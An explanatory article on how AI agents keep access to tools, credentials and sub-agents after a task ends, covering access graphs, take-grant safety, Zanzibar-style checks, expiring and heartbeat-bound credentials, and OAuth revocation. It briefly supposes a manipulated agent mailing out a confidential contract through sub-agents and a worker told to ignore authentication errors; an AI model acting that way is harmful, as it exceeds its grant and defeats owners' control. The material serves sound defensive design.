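# Tracking which capabilities, credentials and sub-agents an AI agent can still invoke

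## What an AI agent can reach, and why access outlasts the task

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The model only produces text. To send an email, it writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of an operation and the values to fill in. The program around the model reads the request, adds any credentials the mail service requires as proof of permission, and sends it to the service. The result comes back to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the model has nothing more to request. What an agent can reach therefore depends on the operations the surrounding software offers, the credentials it holds and the other agents it can call.

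Much of this access keeps working after the job that justified it is done. For example, an agent that finishes a report on Friday may still be able to open the files on Monday. Companies have long had the same problem with the accounts of former employees. It is hard to track what each agent can still invoke, determine whether anyone still needs it to have that access, and revoke the rest.

### Tools, credentials and other agents

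A *tool* is an operation that the software offers to the model. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, describes most tools as wrappers around existing web service interfaces, plus a description the model can read. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software calls them by name. For example, a sample call in the MCP release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) asks for a tool named "search" and passes it the word "otters". An early MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them without a person picking them from a menu, though it also recommends keeping a human in the loop.

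Most useful services require a *credential*, such as a token, key or certificate, as proof of permission. The simplest is an API key, a long secret string that a service gives to a program and that often works until someone deletes it. OAuth controls access more carefully. Before OAuth, people who wanted one application to use their account on another typically gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the application got far too much access, the owner could not limit how long that access lasted, and cutting off one application meant changing the password, which cut off all the others. Under OAuth, the application instead receives an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope (what the application may do) and lifetime.

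Agents also call other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent hands work to another, possibly at a different company. The calling agent reads a public "agent card" that describes the other's skills, sends it a task, and follows the task's progress. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees its card, a task ID and the task's states, but not its tools, memory or plan.

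### Permission, authority and reach

Suppose a user wants some contract files summarised, and the summary checked and then mailed to a client. She authorises a planner, P, which may call a researcher, R, and a reviewer, V. R can use D, an OAuth token for the document store, and V can use M, an API key for the mail service. R and V may also call each other, since R sometimes needs a passage checked and V sometimes needs a source looked up. P holds no credentials, but it can still reach the documents and the mail service through R and V.

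The user and the three agents are *principals*, meaning people, organisations, agents or services that can hold or grant access. A *grant* is a recorded act by which one principal lets another use a resource or call an agent. Access can also exist without such a record, as when someone pastes a key into a chat. The user is the *root* here, the principal whose authority the others take as given and from which their grants derive. A *delegation* is a grant by which an agent passes on some of its own access, as P does when it gives R access for reading and V access for mailing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation is more than dividing up a job, because it also transfers authority and responsibility. They also allow for mutual delegation between collaborating agents, which is the position R and V are in.

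A principal's *permission* is what it may invoke directly. Its *authority* is everything it can bring about, directly or through others. In the example the two differ for everyone:

| Principal | Permission | What its authority adds |
|---|---|---|
| User | Start P | Reading documents and sending mail, through P |
| P | Call R, call V | Reading documents through R, sending mail through V |
| R | Use D, call V | Sending mail through V |
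| V | Use M, call R | Reading documents through R |

A confused or manipulated P could ask R for a confidential contract and ask V to mail it to a stranger, and each step would use a credential that the agent performing it properly holds. An auditor who listed P's credentials would find none and might judge P harmless. R is listed only as a document reader, but it can also get mail sent outside the organization.

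A list of tools, like a list of credentials, does not reliably show what an agent can do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools an agent can see from the actions it is authorised to take. Either can exist without the other. V's software might show the model a "delete mailbox" tool for an action that M does not permit. Or M might permit the deletion when V has no tool for it, in which case the permission goes unused until someone adds the tool or copies the key.

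*Reach* is the set of resources and agents connected to a principal by a path of live grants. A program can compute it from a list of grants. It starts at P, follows each grant, repeats the process from whatever it finds, and skips anything it has already visited. Without that last rule, the search would never end, because R and V can call each other. Their calls form a *delegation loop*, a chain of grants that returns to an agent already in it. Loops also make it harder to settle who should lose access when someone withdraws a grant. Authority is harder to compute than reach because it depends on what the agents along the path do. If R returns only summaries, P reaches the document store but cannot get the full text of a contract from it. Reach therefore tends to overstate authority, which makes it a cautious estimate as long as the list of grants is complete. A missing grant can make the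 estimate too low, which is the more dangerous error.

After the client has the summary and nobody needs the files, D still opens the document store and M still sends mail. This is *stale access*, which is access that still works after the reason for granting it has ended. Both services are working correctly, but they have no way to detect that the job is over, so they accept the same credentials they accepted last week.

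### Where leftover access sits

Stopping P, R and V would not necessarily end all access. A *carrier* is anything that can hold or exercise authority after the agent stops. Tokens, keys, sub-agents, scheduled jobs, webhooks, queued messages and shared sessions are carriers, and people lose track of each in a different way.

Access tokens expire, but the authorization server that issues them may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new ones. Hardt specifies that applications send refresh tokens only to the authorization server, never to the service that holds the data. The operators of the document store therefore see a series of short-lived tokens but not the long-lived one used to obtain them. Agent developers have a strong reason to use refresh tokens because, as South points out, a long task can still be running when its first token expires.

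Tokens can also gain permissions over time. Suppose R needs to read the comments on a contract, but D covers only the text. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. R's software should then request a new token that covers the missing scope and everything it had requested before, because the server names only what the current operation needs, and requesting that alone would lose the earlier permissions. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so after a month of occasional requests, D may cover much more than anyone would have approved at once.

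Keys such as M are easier to forget because nobody has to renew them by a set date. Whoever set up V put the key in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that programs on a machine can read). Under MCP's rules, tools that run on the same machine as the agent should take their credentials from the environment instead of using the OAuth procedure. Other keys are held by the servers an agent connects to, where the agent cannot see them. South describes an MCP server that must log in to Salesforce or GitHub on the agent's behalf, a step that the protocol had not fully standardised and that developers often handled with custom code. Removing the agent's access to that server does not revoke the server's own login.

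A sub-agent can keep running after the agent that started it has crashed or changed course. An A2A call normally waits for the result, but the caller can ask for an immediate return, which leaves the remote task running on its own. A2A also hides the remote agent's internal workings, which makes the protocol convenient but prevents P's owner from seeing whether that agent has engaged other agents. For long tasks, an MCP server can similarly answer a call with a task handle, an identifier the client can use later to check, update or cancel the task. In the 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol maintainers removed the request that listed tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely work out which tasks to show to whom. A client that loses a handle therefore can't use a task list to find out what is still running.

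Scheduled jobs are harder to notice because most of the time they aren't running. If V once arranged for a weekly update to the client, the scheduler may keep a copy of M and use it every Monday, long after anyone has thought about V. A webhook is an address at which one service notifies another when something happens, and it is easy to forget because the registration is stored on someone else's system. An A2A client can register one, along with a token, so that the remote agent can report progress without an open connection. Ghumare notes that the remote agent should retry failed deliveries and that the receiver must check that it created the task. If the client has shut down but the receiving address is still active, the remote agent still has the token and may be able to use it to deliver messages.

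Queued messages are easy to overlook because the decision to send them feels finished. V writes the email, the mail system holds it for an hour, and meanwhile the user withdraws her approval or the client changes contact. Whether withdrawing V's access also stops the message depends on the mail system.

A shared session has no clear owner. If R and V both work through one logged-in browser, neither has a reason to log out when its own part is done. South adds that agents that operate a screen directly bypass the controls that services place on their APIs. MCP dropped its own sessions in July 2026, and the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a server that must remember something give the model an explicit handle, such as a shopping basket number, to pass back in later calls. This makes the state visible, but the model can also give the handle to another agent or leave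 it in a transcript. Whether someone else can use a copy depends on whether the server also checks who presents it.

### What agents add to an old problem

Hardt's complaints about passwords are from 2012, and nearly everything in the previous paragraphs could happen with conventional software. An agent differs because it chooses which services to call while it works. In a conventional program, a developer has already written those calls into the code, so a reviewer can read it and grant only the access it needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that pulls a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Both may produce a good report, but they need quite different access.

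Under their condition, the agent should look for a plan π with *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* is the set available under the current grant. But someone has to fix *G* before anyone knows π, and neither a generous nor a tight *G* leaves the agent with just the permissions the job needs. A generous *G* lets the agent explore, but includes permissions the chosen plan never uses. With a tight *G*, the agent has to keep asking the user for more, and South expects people who face thousands of such requests to approve them by reflex.

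Agents also create new principals as they work. If R starts three helpers to read faster, any earlier diagram of who can call whom is out of date, and South warns that such chains of agents lack clear means of narrowing access at each step. Agents also often act with the user's own identity, so a service's log shows the user instead of R or its helper. This leaves little evidence of which agent still uses a credential.

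An agent may still be acting on permission that was valid when it started but no longer is. Tomašev and colleagues include tasks that run for days or weeks, long enough for a contract to become confidential or for the user to change teams. Zhou and Zhang describe how a delegate can continue after its parent has changed the plan. A stored copy of a document can also outlast the right to open the original. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that such failures would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with malicious text, because team memberships change, records of who may see what go out of date, and people update agents without reviewing their access. The reasoning is persuasive, but there is limited evidence of how often these failures happen. Tallam reports them from one production platform and calls the findings preliminary.

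There are four competing views on how to manage this access. The first is that an organisation should keep a complete record of grants, so that it can look up what any agent can reach and withdraw what nobody needs. The second is that access should expire unless someone renews it, so that forgetting to revoke it does little damage. The third is that agents should pass access only as *capabilities*, unforgeable references that both name a resource and permit its use, so that an agent can act only on what someone has handed to it. The fourth is that every use should be checked by a *reference monitor* in front of each resource, a component that every protected operation must pass through and that can refuse it. Real systems combine these approaches. For example, the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules require the client to send its token with every request, and the server to check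 that token and refuse it once it has expired.

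## The case for a complete record of grants

Suppose that on the Monday after the contract job, someone asks which agents can still send mail. The mail service has a list of the keys it issued, and V's configuration file contains the key M, but neither shows who can call V. Someone has to piece the answer together. The first of the four views is that an organisation should do this before anyone asks, by keeping one record of who may invoke what and computing each agent's reach from it.

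The main argument for a complete record is that what an agent can reach depends on how all the grants combine. P, for example, can mail out a confidential contract by going through two services, neither of which has a record of the whole route.

### From a matrix to a graph

The oldest form of such a record is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971) introduced in *Protection* as a common description of the schemes in existing operating systems. It has a row for each domain (a context in which a program runs with particular powers) and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists what the domain may do to the object. Domains are objects too, so one program's right to call another goes in the same table as its right to read a file. For the running example, the matrix looks like this, with D and M standing for the two credentials and the services behind them:

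| | P | R | V | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | start | | | | |
| P | | call | call | | |
| R | | | call | use | |
| V | | call | | | use |

Each row lists what one principal may invoke, and each column lists who may invoke one thing. Most cells are empty, and in a company with thousands of agents nearly all would be. Lampson therefore suggested storing only the filled cells, as triples of domain, object and access. One triple here is (P, R, call). It can also be drawn as an arrow from P to R labeled "call", so the list of triples is a directed graph.

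The search for P's reach described earlier can run on this graph. In its breadth-first form, it keeps a queue of things it has found but not yet examined:

| Step | Examined | Newly found | Found before | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | R, V | | R, V |
| 2 | R | D | V | V, D |
| 3 | V | M | R | D, M |
| 4 | D | | | M |
| 5 | M | | | empty |

P can reach R, V, D and M. The search examined five principals and resources and followed six arrows, each once. For a record with *n* principals and resources and *m* arrows, the search time grows in proportion to *n* + *m*.

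A program can also follow the arrows backwards. From M it finds V, then P and R, then the user, so the answer to Monday's question is that all four can still cause mail to go out. An operator can also test a change before making it. If she deletes the arrow from P to V and searches again, she finds that P can still reach M, because P can call R and R can call V.

The result is an upper-bound estimate of P's authority, because V may refuse what P asks. For example, V's software might send mail only to the client's address, or a person might have to approve each message. An operator can tighten the estimate by adding such limits to the arrows, as long as ordinary software enforces them. If the refusal depends on V's language model, it's safer to leave the path unchanged, since a differently worded request might succeed.

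### Access the agents could still acquire

The search covers the grants that exist now, but agents make new ones. R might pass D to V, or start a helper and give it a copy of D. Under one rule of Lampson's matrix, a domain can pass on a right only if the right carries a "copy flag", which he added because an undebugged program might otherwise give access away freely. If R holds D without the flag, it can't pass D to anyone. But this rule only determines whether a single step is allowed, and an operator would like to know whether V could *ever* obtain D, after any number of steps.

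Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) made this question exact in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They start from an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, performs a list of simple operations that enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (something that can act) or an object. One command might be "if the first process owns the file, enter *read* for the second process". A command *leaks* a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. The starting matrix is *safe* for that right if no sequence of commands leads to a leak.

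A leak in this sense is not necessarily bad, since any useful system lets people share things. To get a meaningful answer, Harrison and colleagues suggest first removing from the matrix the subjects who could hand over the right but whom we trust not to. The question is then whether the untrusted subjects can get the right by themselves.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will eventually reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues represented the machine using access rights. Each cell of the tape is a subject that owns the next cell. A subject's rights over itself encode the symbol in the cell and, where the machine is currently reading, the machine's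 state. For each possible move, a command checks the state and the symbol, replaces the symbol, and enters the new state at a neighbouring cell. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The final state is also a right, and it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could detect leaks in every system could therefore also tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

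Even a simple system can get into this situation. The commands contain no loops or arithmetic, only tests for rights and short lists of changes. A platform has the same features if its agents can start other agents and its rules for passing on access can test several rights at once.

However, the theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for all systems. Someone might still be able to prove a particular platform safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of platforms. Harrison and colleagues found two such classes. If nothing can create new subjects or objects, safety is decidable, but the known methods can take exponential time. If each command performs only one operation, safety is also decidable, but no command can both create a file and make someone its owner. They called these systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the proof of how hard the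 one-operation case is, and corrected it in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

### Rules that keep the answer computable

A more useful class appeared in the same year. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It represents access as a graph and fixes the rules by which the graph can change. Two of the rights on the arrows, *take* and *grant*, control how other rights spread. Bishop gives four rules in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, where *x* is always a subject:

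- **Take:** if *x* has the take right over *y*, and *y* has rights to *z*, then *x* can acquire any of those rights to *z*.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the grant right over *y*, and *x* has rights to *z*, then *x* can give *y* any of those rights to *z*.
- **Create:** *x* can create something new and receive any set of rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can delete any of its own rights over *y*.

Suppose P runs R on its own machine and can read R's settings, including the token D. In the model, P has the take right over R. R has the right to use D, so the take rule lets P add an arrow labelled "use" from itself to D. R doesn't have to do anything. Before, P could reach D only through R, but now it has direct permission to use D. If the operator later stops R, P can still open the document store.

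A program can decide from the present graph alone whether V could ever obtain D, even though the create rule allows any number of new agents and so an unlimited number of possible futures. This is possible because no rule produces a right to an existing thing from nothing, so every new arrow to D copies a right that already existed. Creating agents also can't link two groups that had no connection before, because a new agent is connected to the rest of the graph only through its creator.

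The direction of a take or grant arrow between two agents also doesn't matter, provided both cooperate. For example, if P can take from R, R can still get P's key. R creates a shared folder, P takes the right to put things in it and puts its key there, and R picks the key up. Agents connected by take or grant arrows in either direction therefore form an *island*, in which every member can obtain whatever any other member has. Rights can also cross between islands through passive objects such as folders, if the arrows along the path follow one of a few patterns. Such a path is called a *bridge*. V can obtain D exactly when a chain of islands and bridges connects V to someone who has D. Bishop shows that checking this takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

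In the running example, suppose every caller can hand its keys to the agents it calls, so each call arrow also carries the grant right. The user and the three agents then form one island, and any of them could end up holding D or M. This result assumes that everyone cooperates. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* separates sharing from theft, in which someone obtains a right although none of its original holders grants it. To steal D, an agent would need the take right over R, the only holder. If no one has that right at the start, no one can acquire it. Preventing agents from reading each other's settings therefore gives the operator a checkable guarantee that D can spread only if R hands it over, though a manipulated R might still do so.

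To benefit from this, an agent platform must make every change of access through a small, fixed set of simple rules. Bishop reports a result by Harrison and Ruzzo that, even in systems where nothing is ever deleted, safety is undecidable if commands can test for two rights at once, but decidable if they can test for only one. So an ordinary approval rule, such as "an agent gets the key if it belongs to the project and holds an approved ticket", can be enough to lose the general guarantee. New agents must also start with only what an existing agent gives them. This restriction matters because programs often inherit the keys in their machine's environment variables. If R's helpers do, the graph has to include those keys.

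Another decidable class that Bishop describes allows more flexible rules but restricts creation. A new agent may never have more rights than its creator, and no two different types of agent may create each other. If researchers could start helpers, for instance, helpers could not start researchers. Developers who want agents to create whatever workers they need would find these restrictions hard to accept.

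Even in the decidable case, the answer covers only rights. R can read a contract and paste its text into a message to V, and V then has the information without having had access to the document store. Bishop uses a separate set of rules to trace how information moves this way.

### Answering queries from a live graph

Lampson himself thought one global table was usually impractical. Among other problems, a public file would need an entry for every domain. Zanzibar, the authorization system that Google engineers described in 2019, avoids the need for such entries by deriving some relationships from others. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) outlines how Zanzibar works. The system stores relationships as tuples of object, relation and subject, which are Lampson's triples in a different order. A schema adds general rules, for example that anyone who can view a folder can view the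 documents in it. If a folder holds a thousand contracts, each contract needs one tuple to place it in the folder, and one more tuple gives R access to all of them.

A service checks whether R may view a contract by sending a query of the form Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*), which tests whether *u* has relation *ℓ* to object *o*. The engine looks for direct tuples on the contract, then follows the relations in the schema's rule for viewing, in this case to the folder. It doesn't need to compute everything R can reach, so it is practical to run the check before each operation. An auditor who wants to know which agents can still open the contract needs the wider search.

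Tallam points out that most such graphs represent people and fixed resources. They rarely include agents as principals, and they treat a delegation as a standing relationship, although an agent's authority should last only for a particular piece of work. Ibrahim and Li try to fill this gap without rewriting the access rules a company already has. They use OpenFGA, an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar that also allows conditions on relationships, such as an expiry time. To an existing set of rules they add agents, sessions (a running instance of an agent) and scopes (a project or department in which a session may operate). For each permission, the new set of authorised principals is

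*existing users* ∪ (*agents in scope* ∩ *agents with a delegation chain*).

People keep exactly the access they had. An agent gets access only if it has an active session in the right scope and a chain of delegations connects it to a user who has the permission. For example, agent R may read a contract if the user may read it, she delegated to P, P delegated to R, and R has a session in the contracts project. Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent their system authorises meets these conditions. If someone removes the user's delegation to P, and no other chain supports R, the next check on R fails too, so nobody has to find R and remove its access separately.

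The theorem requires only that *some* user with the permission stands at the start of a chain. The published schema links a session to an agent but not to the user whose task the agent is doing. If Alice and Bob both delegate to the same planner in the same project, the planner could apparently open Bob's folder while working for Alice. The framework also relies on the underlying engine's requirement that relationships contain no cycles. The schema prevents a delegation chain from returning to a user, but an agent can delegate to another agent, so this rule alone does not exclude the loop between R and V.

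Ibrahim and Li timed checks on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest case had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 tuples. On a machine with 16 GB of memory, the median check took under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than with the same data and no agents. The mean time rose by a factor of 2.2, so some checks became much slower. These figures suggest that the size of the record is not a serious obstacle. They are weaker evidence about long chains of agents, because each chain in the test had at most two further delegations after the first agent.

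Tallam lists seven requirements for authorization in multi-agent systems, and a record of grants helps with some much more than others. It can give agents their own identities and make each delegation explicit and limited. If it also keeps a history, a reviewer can reconstruct who authorized work and find results that came from improper access. But Tallam also requires control over *combinations* of data. R might be allowed to read a contract and a client's accounts, while the user isn't allowed to see what the two reveal together. Every arrow in the graph would be correct, but none would represent the combination. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general.

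### What an entry must hold

A graph of arrows is enough to compute reach, but a person who has to decide whether access should continue needs more. An entry for V could look like this:

| Field | V's entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the contracts team | Someone to ask whether V is still needed |
| Purpose | Check the summary and mail it to the client | Shows when the reason for access has ended |
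| Callable tools and agents | Mail-sending tool, R | Gives the search its arrows |
| Credentials | M's identifier and the places that hold a copy | Lets the operator revoke the key and find its copies |
| Scope | Mail to the client's address only | Narrows the estimate of V's authority |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 | Sets a time after which checks should fail |
| Grantor | P, on the user's behalf | Lets a reviewer trace the grant back to its root |
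| Last use | Friday, 16:10 | Helps to find access that nobody uses |

The entry should contain an identifier for M, not the key itself, because anyone who broke into the inventory would otherwise get every key in the company.

Owner and purpose describe the agent, but most of the other fields describe a particular grant. V has two grants, one for the mail service and one for calling R. If the inventory kept a single date of last use for V, frequent calls to R could hide a mail key that V hadn't used for months. The grantor field also has to allow for several grants of the same access. If a second planner has independently authorised V to send mail, withdrawing P's grant shouldn't affect the second planner's. A record of only what V can currently access wouldn't distinguish the two.

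Authorization systems already store some of this. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, the tuple for a delegation records Alice, the planner agent and an expiry time. That is enough for the system to refuse the planner after the grant expires, but a reviewer could not tell from it why Alice made the grant or whether the planner ever used it.

### What nobody registered

The main objection is that a record covers only what someone has entered. Suppose no one recorded that the scheduler has its own copy of M for V's weekly update. A backward search from M finds V, R, P and the user, but not the scheduler. The operator stops all three agents, sees no remaining path to the mail service, and closes the case. On Monday the scheduler still sends the update. The record may do harm here, because without it she might have revoked M to be safe.

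An entry can also be wrong from the start. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, describes a request to enter a shared workspace that returned a success message even when the software had failed to restrict the session to that workspace. The records then contained a delegation that had never taken effect, and users worked without the isolation they believed they had. In another case, the software fell back on wider access after a similar failure. The developers fixed both problems by making the request fail whenever the software failed to apply the restriction.

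Defenders of the record have a reply to each part of the objection. The record can update automatically when changes pass through known systems. A component in Ibrahim and Li's design adds and removes relationships when events occur, such as a user delegating a task or a session ending. In their tests, writing a small group of tuples took a median of under 10 milliseconds, so the delay in practice will depend mostly on how soon the event arrives. If a user leaves the project at 10:00 and the personnel system reports it at 10:05, her agents keep their access for those five minutes. If the report gets lost, they keep it indefinitely.

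The organisation can run discovery scans to find access that no event recorded. It can compare each service's list of issued keys with the inventory, search configuration files for keys, and check the service's logs for activity it can't explain. In the example, the mail service's log would show M in use on Monday, after the last recorded use by V and after V had stopped. The operator could then infer that another copy exists, though perhaps not where it is. A scan finds only what the scanned systems reveal, so if R has hired an outside agent through A2A, that agent's own tools and helpers remain hidden.

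A stronger reply is to require every service to check the record before acting and to refuse any request whose grant isn't there. An unregistered grant then no longer gives hidden access, because the agent gets an error and someone has to register the grant before the work can continue. But this works only for requests that pass through the check. Ibrahim and Li also assume that every request is checked when they argue that malicious text can't extend an agent's access. The scheduler's copy of M would go straight to the mail service, which will send the message unless it checks the record.

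Lost events are easier to deal with, at least when the delegation had a time limit from the start. OpenFGA evaluates a delegation's condition at each check, so a check made after the expiry time fails even if no one has updated the record.

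## The case for access that expires by itself

The scheduler's copy of M keeps sending mail because nobody knows it exists. If M had expired on Friday at 18:00, Monday's update would have failed without anyone having to find the copy. This is the best argument for the second view, which is that every grant should carry an end date and lapse unless someone renews it. Revoking access requires someone to remember it, find it and notify the services that accept it, whereas a service can enforce an end date just by checking the time. The end date also applies to every copy of the credential, including unrecorded ones.

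### From leases to workload certificates

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied an early version of the idea to workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. When a workstation reads a file, it also receives a *lease*, which guarantees that for a limited time the server won't let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. Until the lease ends, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. If a leaseholder has crashed and can't respond, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change. A lost connection therefore causes a delay, but doesn't leave anyone working from an outdated copy. If the server itself crashes, it can recover safely without a lasting record of its leases, as long as it remembers the longest term it ever granted and waits that long before allowing changes.

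A shorter lease ends access sooner but needs more renewals. If a workstation reads a file *r* times a second and a lease lasts *t* seconds, it must contact the server for about one read in 1 + *rt*. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their own system, so a 10-second lease meant contacting the server for about one read in ten. Longer leases avoided few additional contacts. By the same formula, an agent that makes two requests a second with a five-minute token would contact the issuer about once in 600 requests.

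SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs ("workloads"), gives each program a short-lived certificate that proves its identity to other services. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the typical lifetime as one hour. The program's software collects a new certificate before the old one expires, and an operator can end the program's access by having the issuer stop supplying certificates. Short lifetimes also help against theft. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) explains that developers commonly keep the private key in software, where an intruder can copy it, and replace it often to compensate.

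But an hour is a long time for an agent. If an operator stops P at 12:01, R might hold a certificate that works until 13:00.

### Credentials that need a live parent

Deochake's protocol shortens this period by making a sub-agent's credential depend on a signal that its parent sends every few seconds. With P as the parent and R as the sub-agent, it works as follows:

1. **Issue.** P derives a private key for R from its own secret and R's identifier. It also gives R a credential that contains R's public key and a code linking R to P's signals. The document store saves the public key it needs to check those signals.
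2. **Renewal.** P divides time into periods of, say, 10 seconds. In each period it signs the period's number and sends the signature, called a heartbeat, to its sub-agents.
3. **Use.** When R asks for a document, the store sends it a random number. R signs this number together with P's latest heartbeat and returns both signatures with its credential.
4. **Check.** The store works out the current period from its own clock and refuses R if the heartbeat is more than three periods old. It also checks both signatures and the link between R and P. It doesn't need to contact P or any central server.

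If P stops, R still has the last heartbeat, but it soon becomes too old:

| Time | Event | Age of R's heartbeat | Document store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | P sends a heartbeat | 0 periods | accepts |
| 12:00:05 | Operator stops P | 0 periods | accepts |
| 12:00:10 | First missed heartbeat | 1 period | accepts |
| 12:00:30 | Third missed heartbeat | 3 periods | accepts |
| 12:00:40 | Fourth missed heartbeat | 4 periods | refuses |

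R keeps its access for 35 seconds here. In general, the time is at most

*W* + Δ + ε,

where *W* is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δ is the length of a period (10 seconds) and ε is the largest difference between the clocks of P and the store. Nobody has to reach R or get it to cooperate.

In Deochake's tests, the longest time with these settings was 39.2 seconds, against a bound of 40. With two-second periods, it was 7.8 seconds, against a bound of 8. In one test with three levels of agents, the time was 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound, though Deochake counts it as a pass. In a larger test, Deochake stopped the root of a hierarchy of 49 agents, and the services refused all the others within 16 seconds, against a bound of 20.

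Another test used five workers running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake stopped the agent that had started them, workers with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so they made fewer calls with heartbeats only because they stopped sooner. Deochake also instructed one worker to ignore authentication errors, and the service refused all ten of its attempts. In a separate set of tasks, the heartbeat checks added 0.71% to the total running time.

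These results are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but the headline comparison is too generous. Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing 40 seconds with a token's one-hour lifetime. The improvement is 7.5-fold against a five-minute certificate, which the paper also considers. A thief who copies P's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, so Deochake keeps that key in protected hardware.

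The protocol also lets P cut off R alone by no longer sending it heartbeats while V's continue. This looks weaker because P sends the same signed message to all its sub-agents, so V could pass it to R and the store's check would accept it. In the running example, R and V talk constantly. The protocol also assumes that every agent has a single parent, which doesn't fit an agent that two planners share.

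### Withdrawing access before it expires

Sometimes even a minute is too long to wait for access to expire, and someone has to withdraw it early, which is harder than letting it lapse. In *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for computing across organisations, a service can refuse an expired credential without further evidence, but to refuse one that has not yet expired, it needs separate evidence that someone has revoked it.

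*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines OAuth's standard procedure for revoking tokens. Suppose the user withdraws her approval for R to read documents. R's software sends the authorization server a request to revoke its access token, D. The server confirms that it issued D to this software and then invalidates it. Servers must support revocation for refresh tokens and should support it for access tokens. If a server can revoke only refresh tokens, revoking R's refresh token prevents it from getting new access tokens, but D may still work until it expires.

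Whether the document store stops accepting D depends on the type of token. If D is just a reference to information held by the authorization server, the store has to check D with the server each time R uses it, so it detects the revocation at the next request. *Token introspection*, defined in a separate OAuth standard from 2015, is a common format for this check. It can stop an agent very quickly, but it adds a request to every use, and the store needs a rule for when the server is unreachable. Accepting tokens anyway lets a revoked agent back in, while refusing them means that a fault at the server stops every agent.

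D may instead be self-contained, carrying its scope, its end date and a signature from the issuer that proves both are genuine. The store can then check D without contacting any other system, which is fast and works during an outage. But it can't detect that the server has revoked D unless the two have a separate way to communicate revocations.

An operator may not notice the difference. The authorization software AuthHero uses self-contained access tokens and doesn't keep a list of them. According to its documentation, when it receives a request to revoke one, it returns a success code without looking the token up. A cleanup script could then record that R's access has ended while D still opens the document store.

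Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a compromise in which the server issues short-lived access tokens together with a refresh token. The document store can still check access tokens by itself, and once the server revokes the refresh token, R can use D only until D expires. This is probably the most practical option for services that can't contact the issuer every time a token is used.

The procedure also relies on the agent's own software to make the request, so it doesn't help if that software has crashed or someone has taken it over. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool or an identity provider ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. That would be useful after a break-in, but if the agent acts under the user's identity, it would also cut off the user's other agents and applications.

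Tokens are harder to revoke once agents pass them on. Some tokens let an agent make a narrower copy for another agent without contacting the issuer. South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved, because the issuer has no clear way to reach every copy. However, an expiry date in the original token also applies to the copies.

### How much an agent can do in the meantime

An operator can estimate how many operations remain possible after a withdrawal:

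operations ≤ rate × (remaining lifetime + propagation delay).

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests a budget of this form. The propagation delay is the time the issuer takes to learn of the withdrawal, and it adds to the token's lifetime because the agent can renew its token in the meantime. Suppose R performs 2 operations a second with tokens that last 300 seconds, and the issuer learns of the withdrawal after 30 seconds. In the worst case, R renews its token just before the issuer finds out and uses the new one for another 300 seconds, so it can perform up to 2 × (300 + 30) = 660 operations after the withdrawal. If R has three helpers with their own tokens, the rate must include their operations too.

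With the same 30-second delay, the limit varies as follows:

| Lifetime | 2 operations a second | 100 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7,260 | 363,000 |
| 5 minutes | 660 | 33,000 |
| 40 seconds | 140 | 7,000 |

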